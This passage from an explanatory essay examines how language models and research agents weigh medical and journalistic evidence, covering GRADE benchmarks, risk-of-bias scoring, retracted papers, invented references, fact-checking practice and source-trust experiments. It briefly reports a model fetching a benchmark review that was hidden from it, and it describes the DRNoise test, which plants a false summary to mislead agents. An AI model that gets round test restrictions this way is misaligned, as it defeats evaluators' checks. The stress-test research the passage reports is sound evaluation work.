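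The other reason is that combining two trials can show an effect that neither establishes alone. Suppose two trials each find a relative risk of 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.07. Each interval includes 1.00, so each trial alone is compatible with no effect. A meta-analysis of the two also gives 0.80, but with an interval from 0.65 to 0.98, which excludes 1.00. A model that reads the two abstracts and counts two negative trials will get the answer wrong, even if it evaluates each abstract skeptically.

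In newer tests, the model must also find the evidence. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) drew more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews and hid the reviews from the agents. Their scoring program splits each answer into single facts. Precision measures the share of these facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and recall measures how much of the reviewers' conclusion the answer covers. F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1. The best of these agents, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. Consumer tools such as Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence scored between 0.361 and 0.522, although they could have looked up the review.

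These scores partly reflect strict marking. A true statement lowers precision if the Cochrane review does not mention it. Two experts who labeled the same facts for precision also agreed on only 69 percent of them. The contradictions are more worrying, because some of the consumer tools' answers contradicted an openly available review.

Hiding the reviews was difficult. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a memorized identifier to fetch the text of one hidden review from Europe PMC, a public database of medical papers. Jung and colleagues then closed the loophole.

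### Naming a grade and writing like it

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) is the closest test of GRADE itself. Four open-weight agents searched the medical literature to answer 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. When the agents were allowed to find the review a question came from, their certainty rating was within one level of the reviewers' in 96 to 98 percent of runs.

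That test is easy because the agents retrieved the review itself in more than 80 percent of runs and could copy its grade. Answers one grade off also counted as correct, so an agent that always answered "moderate" would have been right whenever the evidence was graded high, moderate or low, which was the case for 55 of the 65 questions.

The agents had more trouble matching their wording to the grade, which GRADE requires through words such as "likely" and "may". They failed in 19 to 33 percent of runs, and 78 percent of the wording errors were overstatements. A typical answer stated that the evidence had low certainty, then reported that the treatment "makes little or no difference". Of the answers from agents that had read the review, 18 percent still overstated its conclusion.

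A language model did the scoring, and physicians have not yet checked it. Gumus does not settle whether an unhedged statement of no difference should count as an overstatement. Such statements make up 92 of the 202 cases across both parts of the study. Under GRADE they should count, because readers need the word "may" just as much when low-certainty evidence suggests that a drug has no effect.

When Gumus hid the reviews, average scores fell from between 0.84 and 0.90 to between 0.32 and 0.57, partly because agents in 43 of 160 runs kept searching until they ran out of messages. The errors also changed: agents with the finished review had dropped its caution, but agents that could see only scattered studies were too cautious. Of 17 failed answers that Gumus had an AI system examine, ten rated the evidence as weaker than the reviewers had, and only two overclaimed.

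Using evidence for a particular patient is harder still. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked ten models 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines, and every model got at least 311 right. The researchers then gave the models 365 real laboratory reports without telling them the clinical problem. On average, the models earned 77 percent of the points for picking out the relevant information, but only 16.5 percent for stating the applicable rule and naming a source for it. All ten scored higher on applying evidence than on stating and sourcing the rule, so some probably used rules without citing them.

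### Judging whether a trial is biased

Researchers have more often tested models on one part of GRADE, assessing the risk of bias in a single trial. The standard tool for this, RoB 2, has five domains: randomization, departures from the assigned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting.

In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, GPT-5 agreed with human assessors on the overall judgment with a kappa of 0.78, while the older o3-mini and GPT-3.5 reached 0.42 to 0.44. That would put GPT-5 above most of the human pairs who have rated evidence with GRADE. But *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* reports a median kappa of 0.33 between ChatGPT-o3 and the study's panel of assessors. The original review teams agreed with the panel less, with a median of 0.28, and with ChatGPT-o3 less still, at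 0.14.

The studies also differ on which domains are hard for the models. GPT-5 and the two older models did well on departures from the assigned treatment and poorly on measurement of the outcome. ChatGPT-o3's agreement with the panel was almost nil on departures from treatment and somewhat better on outcome measurement. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* also found departures from treatment the weakest domain, and its models matched Cochrane's overall judgment 57.5 or 70 percent of the time, depending on the kind of effect assessed. According to *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, that model agreed with human reviewers more often than some pairs of humans agree with each other, but less often than the best pairs, who agree about 80 percent of the time.

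Newer models may well be better at assessing bias, but agreement with one set of assessors can't show that they are when another set would have given different answers. A developer who wants a model to do this work should have at least two people rate the same trials to see how much agreement is possible.

### Multiplying a claim by its study design

Some developers avoid asking a model for a grade and build the evidence hierarchy into a formula. Bâra and Oprea (2026), in *Too much evidence, too little time*, describe SCEPTER, a system that turns a description of a patient into recommendations. It proposes several explanations for the patient's problem, searches PubMed for each and has a language model extract single claims from the abstracts. The model gives each claim a relevance score *R* for how well it fits the patient and a validation score *V* for the quality of the methods, both between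 0 and 1. The system then multiplies *V* by a weight for the study's design:

| Study design | Weight |
|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 1.00 |
| Systematic review | 0.95 |
| Randomized trial | 0.90 |
| Cohort or other observational study | 0.70 |
| Case-control study | 0.60 |
| Cross-sectional study | 0.55 |
| Case series | 0.40 |
| Case report | 0.35 |
| Expert opinion | 0.25 |

A third number, *E*, measures how much literature there is on the explanation. If the search keeps *N* papers, *n* of them from the last five years, then

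*E* = 1 − 1 / (1 + (*N* + 1.5*n*)/10),

and the claim's total score is 0.4*R* + 0.2*E* + 0.4*V*.

Bâra and Oprea's main example is a 22-year-old student with anxiety and insomnia who has gone from one cup of coffee a day to five. One explanation is that caffeine is making both problems worse. Suppose the search keeps 45 papers on this, 30 of them recent, so *E* is 0.90. The table lists four possible claims, with invented values for *R* and for *V* before weighting.

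| Claim | *R* | *V* before weighting | *V* after weighting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: students who drink more coffee are more anxious | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Randomized trial: giving up caffeine reduces anxiety | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Expert opinion: anxious students should drink less coffee | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Meta-analysis of surveys: coffee drinkers are more anxious | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

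The weights help with the first two claims. Without them, the survey would score higher than the trial (0.86 to 0.78), even though you can't tell from a survey whether coffee makes students anxious or anxious students drink more coffee. But a meta-analysis of such surveys has the same limitation, and it gets the full weight of 1.00. GRADE reviewers would initially rate that evidence as low, however many surveys it combined. A meta-analysis of the old studies linking coffee to pancreatic cancer would also get full weight.

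SCEPTER then makes the problem worse by basing its recommendations mainly on claims that no other claim matches or beats on all three of *R*, *E* and *V*. Here the meta-analysis beats the trial on *R* and *V* and ties on *E*, so the trial, which is the only randomized evidence, drops off the main list.

The system also loses information because it ranks claims separately and never assesses the evidence as a whole. Its formula omits effect sizes and confidence intervals. If two trials each gave a relative risk of 0.80 with an interval crossing 1, SCEPTER could record two findings of "no effect" and merge them as duplicates, while a meta-analysis would find a benefit. *E* depends only on the number of papers and how recent they are, so 45 papers that found nothing raise it as much as 45 that found harm. The system doesn't count unpublished trials, so it would have missed most of the failed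 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA.

The final label has the same weakness. SCEPTER calls a recommendation "Strong" if at least two randomized trials or meta-analyses support it. Under GRADE, evidence from two small, unblinded trials with wide confidence intervals could be rated low or very low certainty, and even high-certainty evidence would not settle whether to recommend the treatment.

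Five psychologists rated SCEPTER's output for 150 student counseling cases between 4.5 and 5.0 out of 5. The ratings are evidence that the psychologists found it useful, particularly for saving time, but weak evidence that its recommendations were right, because Bâra and Oprea did not compare the recommendations with systematic reviews. They also did not test the effect of changing only the weights.

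Study-design levels can also be used to train a model. In *Med-R³* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a second model assigns each retrieved document a level from 1 (most credible) to 6. During one stage of training, the model being trained receives more reward for retrieving documents with better levels. This could teach it to look for reviews and trials before opinions, but the method still rates each document separately.

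### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Even a well-designed study can't be trusted if its data are unreliable. When someone reports a serious problem with a published paper, the journal's editors look into it, sometimes with the researchers' university. If they decide that readers can no longer rely on the findings, they publish a retraction notice, normally with a reason. The publisher marks the article's web page and often adds "RETRACTED" to the title. It should also report the retraction to Crossref, which registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers. PubMed links its entry for the paper to the notice. The journalists of Retraction Watch built a separate database of retractions, which Crossref acquired in 2023.

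Any of these steps can fail and leave a gap in the record. Even when they all work, they don't change the copies that people have already downloaded. A model's training data may contain these copies, along with news stories and web pages written before the retraction.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each paper had been retracted. The papers had attracted a lot of public attention, and journals had retracted them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25, and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19. All three missed the same 125, so asking a second model would not have helped much.

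Even the correct answers often came with a wrong explanation. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data. The journal's stated reason was that the paper did not accurately describe where the materials came from or how the team made its measurements and processed its data.

False alarms were rare. Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 papers that had not been retracted and got 28 false claims from titles and abstracts, or about 0.06 percent of the usable answers. A warning from memory would still usually be wrong, because so few papers are retracted. If one paper in 1,000 is retracted, a model that catches 18 percent of retractions and has this false-alarm rate would flag 18 retracted papers out of 100,000, along with about 60 that had not been retracted.

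When the models missed a retraction, their explanations often cited the lack of any sign of one in the title or abstract. This repeats the mistake of reading "no replacement recorded" as "in force", and it is worse here because an abstract is not a status record. The models usually used a retraction label when the text carried one. Three of the supposedly sound papers turned out to be retracted and had "RETRACTED:" in their titles. When the models had the full text, their output noted the retraction in eight of nine cases.

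A model can't make up for a missing label by looking for mistakes in the paper. Thelwall also asked the models whether each article contained clear methodological errors. Gemma 3 flagged them in at least 97 percent of the articles in every journal, and the other two models flagged them in most.

All of this concerns models without web access. An assistant that searches can do much better if it opens the publisher's page or a retraction database and acts on what it finds. One of Gumus's agents failed to act on such information when it read a 2020 Cochrane review. The review's PubMed entry mentioned that newer reviews now covered the question, but the agent did not look for them. It reported low certainty, when the current review had high-certainty evidence of no difference.

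SCEPTER has a rough filter that may catch some retracted papers. It gives a very low relevance score to any paper whose abstract is shorter than 150 characters, and Bâra and Oprea say these papers typically include retracted records. But PubMed usually keeps the abstract of a retracted paper, so many would pass the filter. Looking up each paper's identifier in the Retraction Watch data would be simpler and more reliable.

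### References that do not exist

Models asked for a medical reference from memory often invent one. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it. A program then searched for each title the models gave in four indexes of scientific papers.

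Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 percent named a paper that does not exist, as far as the indexes show. Only 14.9 percent were correct in every detail the researchers checked. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3 percent of their responses naming an apparently nonexistent paper and 31.8 percent fully correct.

The rate of invented references ranged from 10.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 percent for the small model Ministral 3B. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low largely because it declined to answer 52.1 percent of the time. When it answered, it invented 21.3 percent of the references, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which invented 13.0 percent and hardly ever declined. Declining is still the better response when a model has no reliable reference to give.

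The passages may have been harder than usual. In 50 of the 69, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was a published fabrication, so there may have been no real paper that fitted the text well. The models seldom repeated it and generally made up a new one.

Many references to real papers were also wrong in some detail. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the list of authors was right only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had invented the others. In other responses, the title was real but the identifier belonged to an unrelated paper. One model paired the title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

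Models answering questions about Colombian law, by contrast, seldom cited a provision that does not exist, probably because a guessed article number usually matches a real article of the law. A guessed PubMed number often matches a real paper too, but a guessed title almost never does. A program therefore has to check that the number and title belong to the same paper, just as it has to check that a case name and citation belong to the same case.

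Topaz and colleagues tested the models without search, and search seems to prevent most invented citations. Gumus's four agents had search tools, and a program checked every identifier they cited against the ones they had retrieved. Only ten of 886 answers cited an identifier the agent had not retrieved. Eight of these were typing errors, two of which led to a different real paper.

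## How journalists check sources, and whether models rank sources as they do

A program can confirm that a paper exists by looking up its identifier. Much of what journalists rely on, such as a politician's speech, an unfamiliar website or a witness's account of a fire, has no identifier. Journalism also has no citator, and no accepted ranking of sources like medicine's ranking of study designs. Fact-checkers instead trace each claim to its origin and look for someone else who can confirm it.

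### One claim, before and after publication

At magazines with a checking department, such as the *New Yorker*, someone other than the writer confirms an article's factual statements one by one before publication. Fact-checking organizations such as PolitiFact check claims that politicians and others have already made in public.

*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) describes a fourth-grade textbook, *Our Virginia*, which stated that thousands of African Americans fought for the Confederacy in the Civil War, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. No evidence supports this claim.

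Suppose a magazine writer had made the same claim. The checker would split it up, because thousands of Black soldiers could have served without Jackson commanding any of them, and ask the writer for the source of each part. The textbook's author, Joy Masoff, said she had done her research on the internet. One of the websites she used belonged to the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a group that honors Confederate soldiers. Because the group is modern and has an interest in the answer, the checker would also look for records from the war. The only Confederate document on drafting Black soldiers is an order issued seventeen days before Lee's surrender in April 1865, and Jackson had died in May 1863. A missing record proves little by itself, but armies keep lists of their units, so two battalions should have left some trace.

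The checker would then call a historian who had not relied on the same website, and tell the writer what the historian said. If neither the historian nor the writer could produce evidence, the magazine would cut the sentence and the checker would record the reason.

The *Washington Post*, which broke the story in October 2010, had to work from the printed book without Masoff's notes, and its reporter could only ask her for her sources. A fact-checking organization is in the same position. It can search the same records and call the same historian, but it can't change the book, and many readers of the claim will never see its article. It also has to correct that article if it turns out to be wrong.

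### What the fact-checkers' code requires

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) is part of the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit journalism school in Florida. The network introduced a code for fact-checking organizations in 2016. It has about 180 signatories, based on IFCN's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026), which gives 141 organizations as 77.5 percent of the total.

IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets out 31 criteria under five headings: fairness, sources, funding and organization, methods, and corrections. Signatories must use the best available primary source or explain why they used a secondary one. They must check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one source is relevant. They must provide links so that readers can repeat the work, present the evidence for and against the claim, and disclose any interests their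 sources have in it. They should try to contact whoever made the claim, but they need not delay the article for a late reply.

The code asks for more than one named source, which is weaker than asking for independent ones. Two named experts who both took a claim from the Sons of Confederate Veterans' website would satisfy it. The rule about primary sources partly makes up for this, because a checker who traces both experts' statements to their origin will find the same website.

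To join the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), an organization submits evidence for each criterion to an outside assessor, often a journalism professor or researcher who knows the country. The assessor makes a recommendation, and the network's advisory board votes. In one published assessment, of the Irish news site TheJournal.ie, the assessor commented on each criterion and recommended accepting the site "with edits" (IFCN, 2018). Signatories must repeat the process to keep their status. *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020* (Orsek and Ozsoy, 2020) reports that the network accepted 81 applications that year, 58 of them renewals, and rejected more than 15. Missing or inadequate sources were among the usual reasons for rejection.

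This is a form of peer review, and it shares the usual weakness that fact-checkers decide whether other fact-checkers qualify. The board's independent members do not vote on applications, according to IFCN's *Advisory Board*. The network certifies an organization's procedures but does not guarantee its articles. In 2020 it received 167 complaints about signatories and judged 14 legitimate. Many of the others concerned individual fact checks made for Facebook, and the network does not settle those disputes. It is unclear how consistently assessors apply the criteria. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* (Gehrke and Heinrich, 2026) interviewed 16 assessors and board members because researchers had rarely studied this work.

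### Choosing and rating claims

Critics object that fact-checkers who follow the code still choose which claims to check. An organization that examines one party's speeches more often will probably find more falsehoods in them. Under the code, signatories should choose claims mainly by their reach and importance and publish how they do it, but they don't have to check equal numbers from each side. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who worked on the 2020 revision, told Poynter that equal numbers would be wrong when one side makes more checkable claims, because this "creates a false balance and harms honest debate."

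He is right about quotas. But importance is also a matter of judgment, and fact-checkers don't choose claims at random. A tally of one party's false ratings therefore can't show how often its politicians say false things.

Rating a claim takes judgment too. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". In 2018, the political scientist Chloe Lim compared its ratings with those of the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that the two seldom checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale. Citator editors and GRADE reviewers have the same difficulty. The code does not require a rating, and addresses this difficulty by having fact-checkers show readers the evidence so that they can judge for themselves.

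Language models are poor at predicting these ratings. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Working from memory, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect and PolitiFact's six labels count equally. Reasoning before answering added 0.06 on average, and web search helped some models more than others. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

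The researchers concluded that access to the right information matters more than reasoning. That is plausible, but PolitiFact writes its articles to explain its ratings, so the high score shows that a model can use a finished fact check. It is little evidence that the model could produce one.

### Why leaving a page beat studying it

Fact-checkers need a quick way to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar website. Wineburg and McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, watched ten historians with PhDs, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students try to do this. According to Stanford News (2017), their group had already tested 7,804 students, from middle school to college, and found them easy to fool, but for this study they chose people they expected to do well. The participants used live websites, could go anywhere online, and thought aloud as they worked. They did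 six tasks, and the paper reports three.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying from two medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500, and broke away from the Academy in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians wavered between the two, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College.

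The College's article had an abstract, an author with a medical degree and a list of references. Seven historians remarked on the references, and several said the references made them trust the page more. But the list shows only that the author cited some respectable journals. A reader would have to open those journals to learn whether they support the article.

The fact-checkers left the College's opening page after 32 seconds on average. One left after eight seconds, searched for the group's name and read about its origins on Wikipedia. When he came back, he noticed the advice that "no group should be singled out" and recognized it as an argument against programs that protect gay students. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

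Another task used an article on minimumwage.com warning that Danish-style wages would raise American food prices and eliminate jobs. The site lists its sponsor as the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organization. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute. Every fact-checker discovered this, in an average of 3 minutes and 25 seconds. Six historians discovered it in an average of six minutes, and ten students in about seven.

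Some participants left the page but learned nothing by doing so. One historian typed "minimum wage.com" into Google and got a page of results from the organization she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", got similar results, and went back to the original site.

Leaving a website helps when it leads to sources the publisher doesn't control. A group that wants to mislead can copy a logo, an abstract and a .org address as easily as an honest group can, so studying those features closely doesn't separate the two. The misleading group has much less influence over what newspapers and critics write about it. One fact-checker found an entry on SourceWatch, a website about lobbying groups, that quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the Institute and seen no sign of an office. She followed the citation to a public radio story and confirmed the quotation. She traced the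 claim well, but both pages relied on the same reporter, so she still had only one person's account of the missing office.

The third task asked who had paid the legal fees of nine students who sued over California's teacher tenure laws. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. The Stanford students were fastest, at 1 minute 42 seconds, and the fact-checkers slowest, at 2 minutes 8 seconds. But the researchers also scored the sources behind each answer, and the fact-checkers averaged 3.6 out of 4 while the Stanford students averaged 2.3. One Stanford student took Welch's name from a site run by a teachers' union that opposed the lawsuit and stopped there, so he would have accepted a wrong name just as readily.

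One of the historians went straight to the original court filing, as historians learn to do, and read it for nearly three minutes. A primary source is the best evidence only when it contains the information needed, and this filing never mentions Welch.

The study was small, and its tasks suited the fact-checkers. Minimumwage.com conceals who is behind it, and participants earned points for finding out. A site with an honest sponsor and bad statistics would have tested a different skill. Knowing that a restaurant lobby paid for the article is a reason to check its figures on Denmark, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did, so people in other professions can learn the habit.

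### Whether models discard a bad source

Wineburg and McGrew stress that lateral reading also depends on knowing which outlets deserve trust. *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measured whether language models act on such knowledge. GPT-4o wrote documents in the style of seven sources: the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site, and unsigned conspiratorial rants labeled "Unknown". The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that no model could answer from memory. Each document carried a label giving its source, and the models were prompted to evaluate the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

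The test has three tasks. In the first, the only document that answers the question is unreliable, and the model should reply "I don't know". In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, such as an encyclopedia article that puts an institute's annual budget at $11 billion and a story in which a character thinks it is $9.5 billion. In the third, the model must write a factual summary from two documents without using a fact that appears only in the unreliable one.

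The table gives the failure rates, in percent, when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was from *Britannica*.

| Failure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from fan fiction alone | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 | 71.3 |
| Does not give *Britannica*'s figure when the two conflict | 24.3 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
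| Puts the fan fiction's fact in a summary | 29.5 | 79.0 | 33.5 | 48.7 | 6.7 |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the encyclopedia over the story when they disagreed. When nothing contradicted the story, o3 repeated the story's figure almost every time and included the story's fact in about half of its summaries. The model could rank the two sources, but it often used uncontradicted claims that a magazine checker would treat as unconfirmed.

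The first row probably overstates the problem. The prompt told models to discard sources that were "less trustworthy", an instruction that is hard to apply when only one document covers the subject. Someone who asks about an agency that exists only in a story may also want the story's answer. The summaries are better evidence because the models had a reliable document to work from.

Ahdritz and Kleiman found that every model could correctly identify the better sources when asked. The models had more trouble applying that judgment while writing. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "not a factual source" and that caution was needed. Its draft then mentioned that the agency might run grant programs, and its final summary named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which appeared only in the fan fiction. The agents that gave evidence a low certainty grade and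 then wrote as if it were strong made a similar mistake.

Some failures were only refusals to answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman added conflicting details, such as the color of someone's shirt, to pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. Gemini failed on 24 percent of these pairs, but it answered "I don't know" 22 percent of the time, which the scoring counts as a failure, so it seldom gave the unreliable site's answer. Its explanations, when requested, usually described Reuters as more trustworthy, so it had the information it needed to choose.

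The order of the documents, which has nothing to do with their reliability, also affected some models. GPT-4o often did better when the reliable document came last, while Llama 3.3 70B did better when it came first.

All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. The models also had no search tool, so they could use what they had learned about an outlet in training but couldn't look up an unfamiliar one.

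### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed familiar outlets from the test altogether. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, place or organization that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The models had to choose between the two answers. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source, such as a town's civil registry or a social media user, and measured

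source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources).

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50 percent without sources, and 60 percent when a newspaper backs A and a private person backs B, its preference for the newspaper over the person is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources corrects for how likely the model was to choose A anyway.

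Overall, the models ranked government bodies first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government bodies and newspapers to either kind of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Most of them rarely chose the option to say that the question could not be answered, even though two invented sources give little basis for a choice.

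Models seem to rank real news outlets much as professionals do. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed image-reading models the same news articles under different newspaper names and asked whether each was a credible source. The main model's answers implied a probability of over 99 percent that the *New York Times* was credible, and about 1 percent for the *National Enquirer*. It ranked eight outlets in an order close to that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, though it rated the *Daily Mail* higher than the website does. It also still rated a respected newspaper as credible when the article contained warning signs, so a model can rely on an outlet's reputation instead of the evidence in the article.

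### Why repetition is not corroboration

Schuster and colleagues then showed models a government table and a conflicting table from social media users. They varied how often the users' table appeared and how many users it named. The shift is the average change in the models' preference from when one user's table appeared once.

| Support for the social media answer | Shift in points | Side the models preferred |
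|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table naming two users | 6.2 | Government |
| The same user's table shown twice | 30.0 | Social media |

Repeating one user's table added no information, but it influenced the models almost as much as a table from a second user. Naming a second user without repeating the table hardly influenced them. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text and very little to the number of people behind it. Psychologists have long found a similar weakness in people, who rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

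To see why the copy should count for nothing, suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. A source would report it 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. The rule for updating the odds is

odds after a report = odds before × P(report if true) / P(report if false).

One report changes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80 percent. A second source that investigated separately multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:1, or 94 percent. But someone who copies the first report would do so whether the claim was true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4:1. If Masoff took her claim about Jackson from the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a reader who found it in both places would still have only one source.

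Two users who gave the same answer might be separate witnesses, so a model could reasonably give them somewhat more weight than one. Nothing in the prompt showed whether they were, which a journalist would try to find out by asking how each of them knew.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better on Gemma 3 4B, the one small model they tried it on. They trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition in the comparison between government and social media sources from 33.2 points to 7.2.

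The experiments used open-weight models, short tables and forced choices with no reasoning beforehand, so stronger models that can reason may be less swayed by repetition. A program could have deleted the duplicate tables in the experiments, but real copies are harder to recognize because newspapers reword press releases and websites summarize each other without saying so. Deleting every page that agrees with another would also discard independent confirmation. An agent with a search tool can trace two pages to their origins, as the fact-checker did with the reporter's visit, provided it doesn't stop searching as soon as the pages agree.

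## Research agents given one false summary

A fact-checker should trace a summary back to the original records. *DRNoise* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether research agents do this when the summary is false and they can access the records that contradict it.

### Two sets of records and a false review

The benchmark has 100 tasks. In one, the agent has to work out which supplier held a current safety certification on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, Brindle Components, so the agent has to assemble it from business records. A vendor directory gives Brindle the code V-73 and a competitor, Orison Fabrication, the code V-18. Other records list when each certification expires and when each shipment was due and arrived. A second set of records leads to the same answer through the accounts department's codes and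 the arrival times at the gate.

In the clean condition, the agent can search both sets of records, which are mixed into a large collection of unrelated documents. For the noisy condition, Nie and colleagues kept all the true records and added one document, a review from an imaginary trade publication, *ProcurementPulse*. The review presents Orison as the supplier that met both requirements but gives no expiry date or delivery time.

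The other tasks work the same way. They fall into ten families of ten tasks each, which include finding the latest qualifying date, ranking three candidates, adding up costs and tracing a discrepancy to its source. The full set contains 1,650 true records and 100 false summaries.

Rejecting the review takes less evidence than answering the question. A single late shipment rules out Orison, but to name Brindle, the agent needs Brindle's certification, all three of its deliveries and grounds for excluding every other supplier.

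### How often the agents switched answers

Nie and colleagues ran five models in the same simple agent, which had one search tool and received passages from five documents per search. A fall in accuracy would not by itself show that an agent had adopted the summary's answer, because it could have made some other mistake. They therefore also measured conditional deference:

conditional deference = tasks solved without the summary but answered with its false claim once it is there / all tasks solved without the summary.

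The table gives averages over three runs, in percent, for the four models that did well in the clean condition.

| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, noisy | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |

The fifth model, Qwen3-32B, solved only 13 percent of the clean tasks, so its smaller drop is weak evidence of robustness. Skill at the tasks does not predict resistance to the false summary very well. MiMo and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without the summary, but MiMo switched to the false answer far more often.

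Nie and colleagues used a single GPT-5.4 run as the baseline for their follow-up experiments. It solved 81 tasks without the summary. With the summary, it gave the false answer on 68 of these, the right answer on 12 and a different wrong answer on one. Ten of the 81 were yes-or-no questions, where any wrong answer matches the planted one, but at least 62 of the other 71 also switched.

The result also held with a different agent and a different search engine. In MiroFlow, a more elaborate research agent, GPT-5.4's score fell from 70 percent to 22 percent. When Nie and colleagues replaced the original agent's search engine with a keyword-matching one, the agent solved only 23 clean tasks and switched its answer on all 23.

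The benchmark has no condition in which the only summary is true, so it cannot measure the effort wasted on checking a summary that is right. An agent that ignored every summary would get full marks, but in ordinary research many summaries are right, and using them saves a great deal of work.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, tested both cases with smaller agents that searched Wikipedia. Eight paraphrased copies of a true claim raised accuracy from 17–26 percent to 48–57 percent, while eight copies of a false claim lowered it from the same baseline to 5–9 percent. One of the agents, Search-R1, averaged 2.49 searches per question without the copies and about 1.9 with either true or false copies. It evidently stopped searching when it found a passage that stated an answer, which helped only when the passage was right.

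### Failing to find the evidence and failing to use it

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record along with the false summary in all 100 noisy runs. But its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it retrieved a complete set of records in only 16 runs, down from 45. It had a complete set in only 10 of the 68 tasks on which it switched.

That last figure probably understates how informed the agent was. In the clean condition it solved 81 tasks but retrieved a complete set in only 45 runs, so it could often solve a task without one, perhaps by combining records from both sets. One record may also be enough to refute a summary, so some of the other 58 runs may well have contained a refutation.

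Nie and colleagues separate the two ways of going wrong with a formula:

P(false answer) = (1 − *r*) × δ₀ + *r* × δ₁.

Here *r* is the probability that the agent finds a refutation before it stops. The agent gives the false answer with probability δ₀ if it finds no refutation and δ₁ if it finds one. Better searching raises *r*, and better use of the evidence lowers δ₁.

Three of the GPT-5.4 runs illustrate the difference. In one, the agent had to find the code name for an experiment. It searched twice, got the same five documents both times, and gave the false summary's answer, "Silver Larch". The records it had seen were still compatible with both that name and the right one, "Blue Heron". Without the summary, the agent had found "Blue Heron" in four searches.

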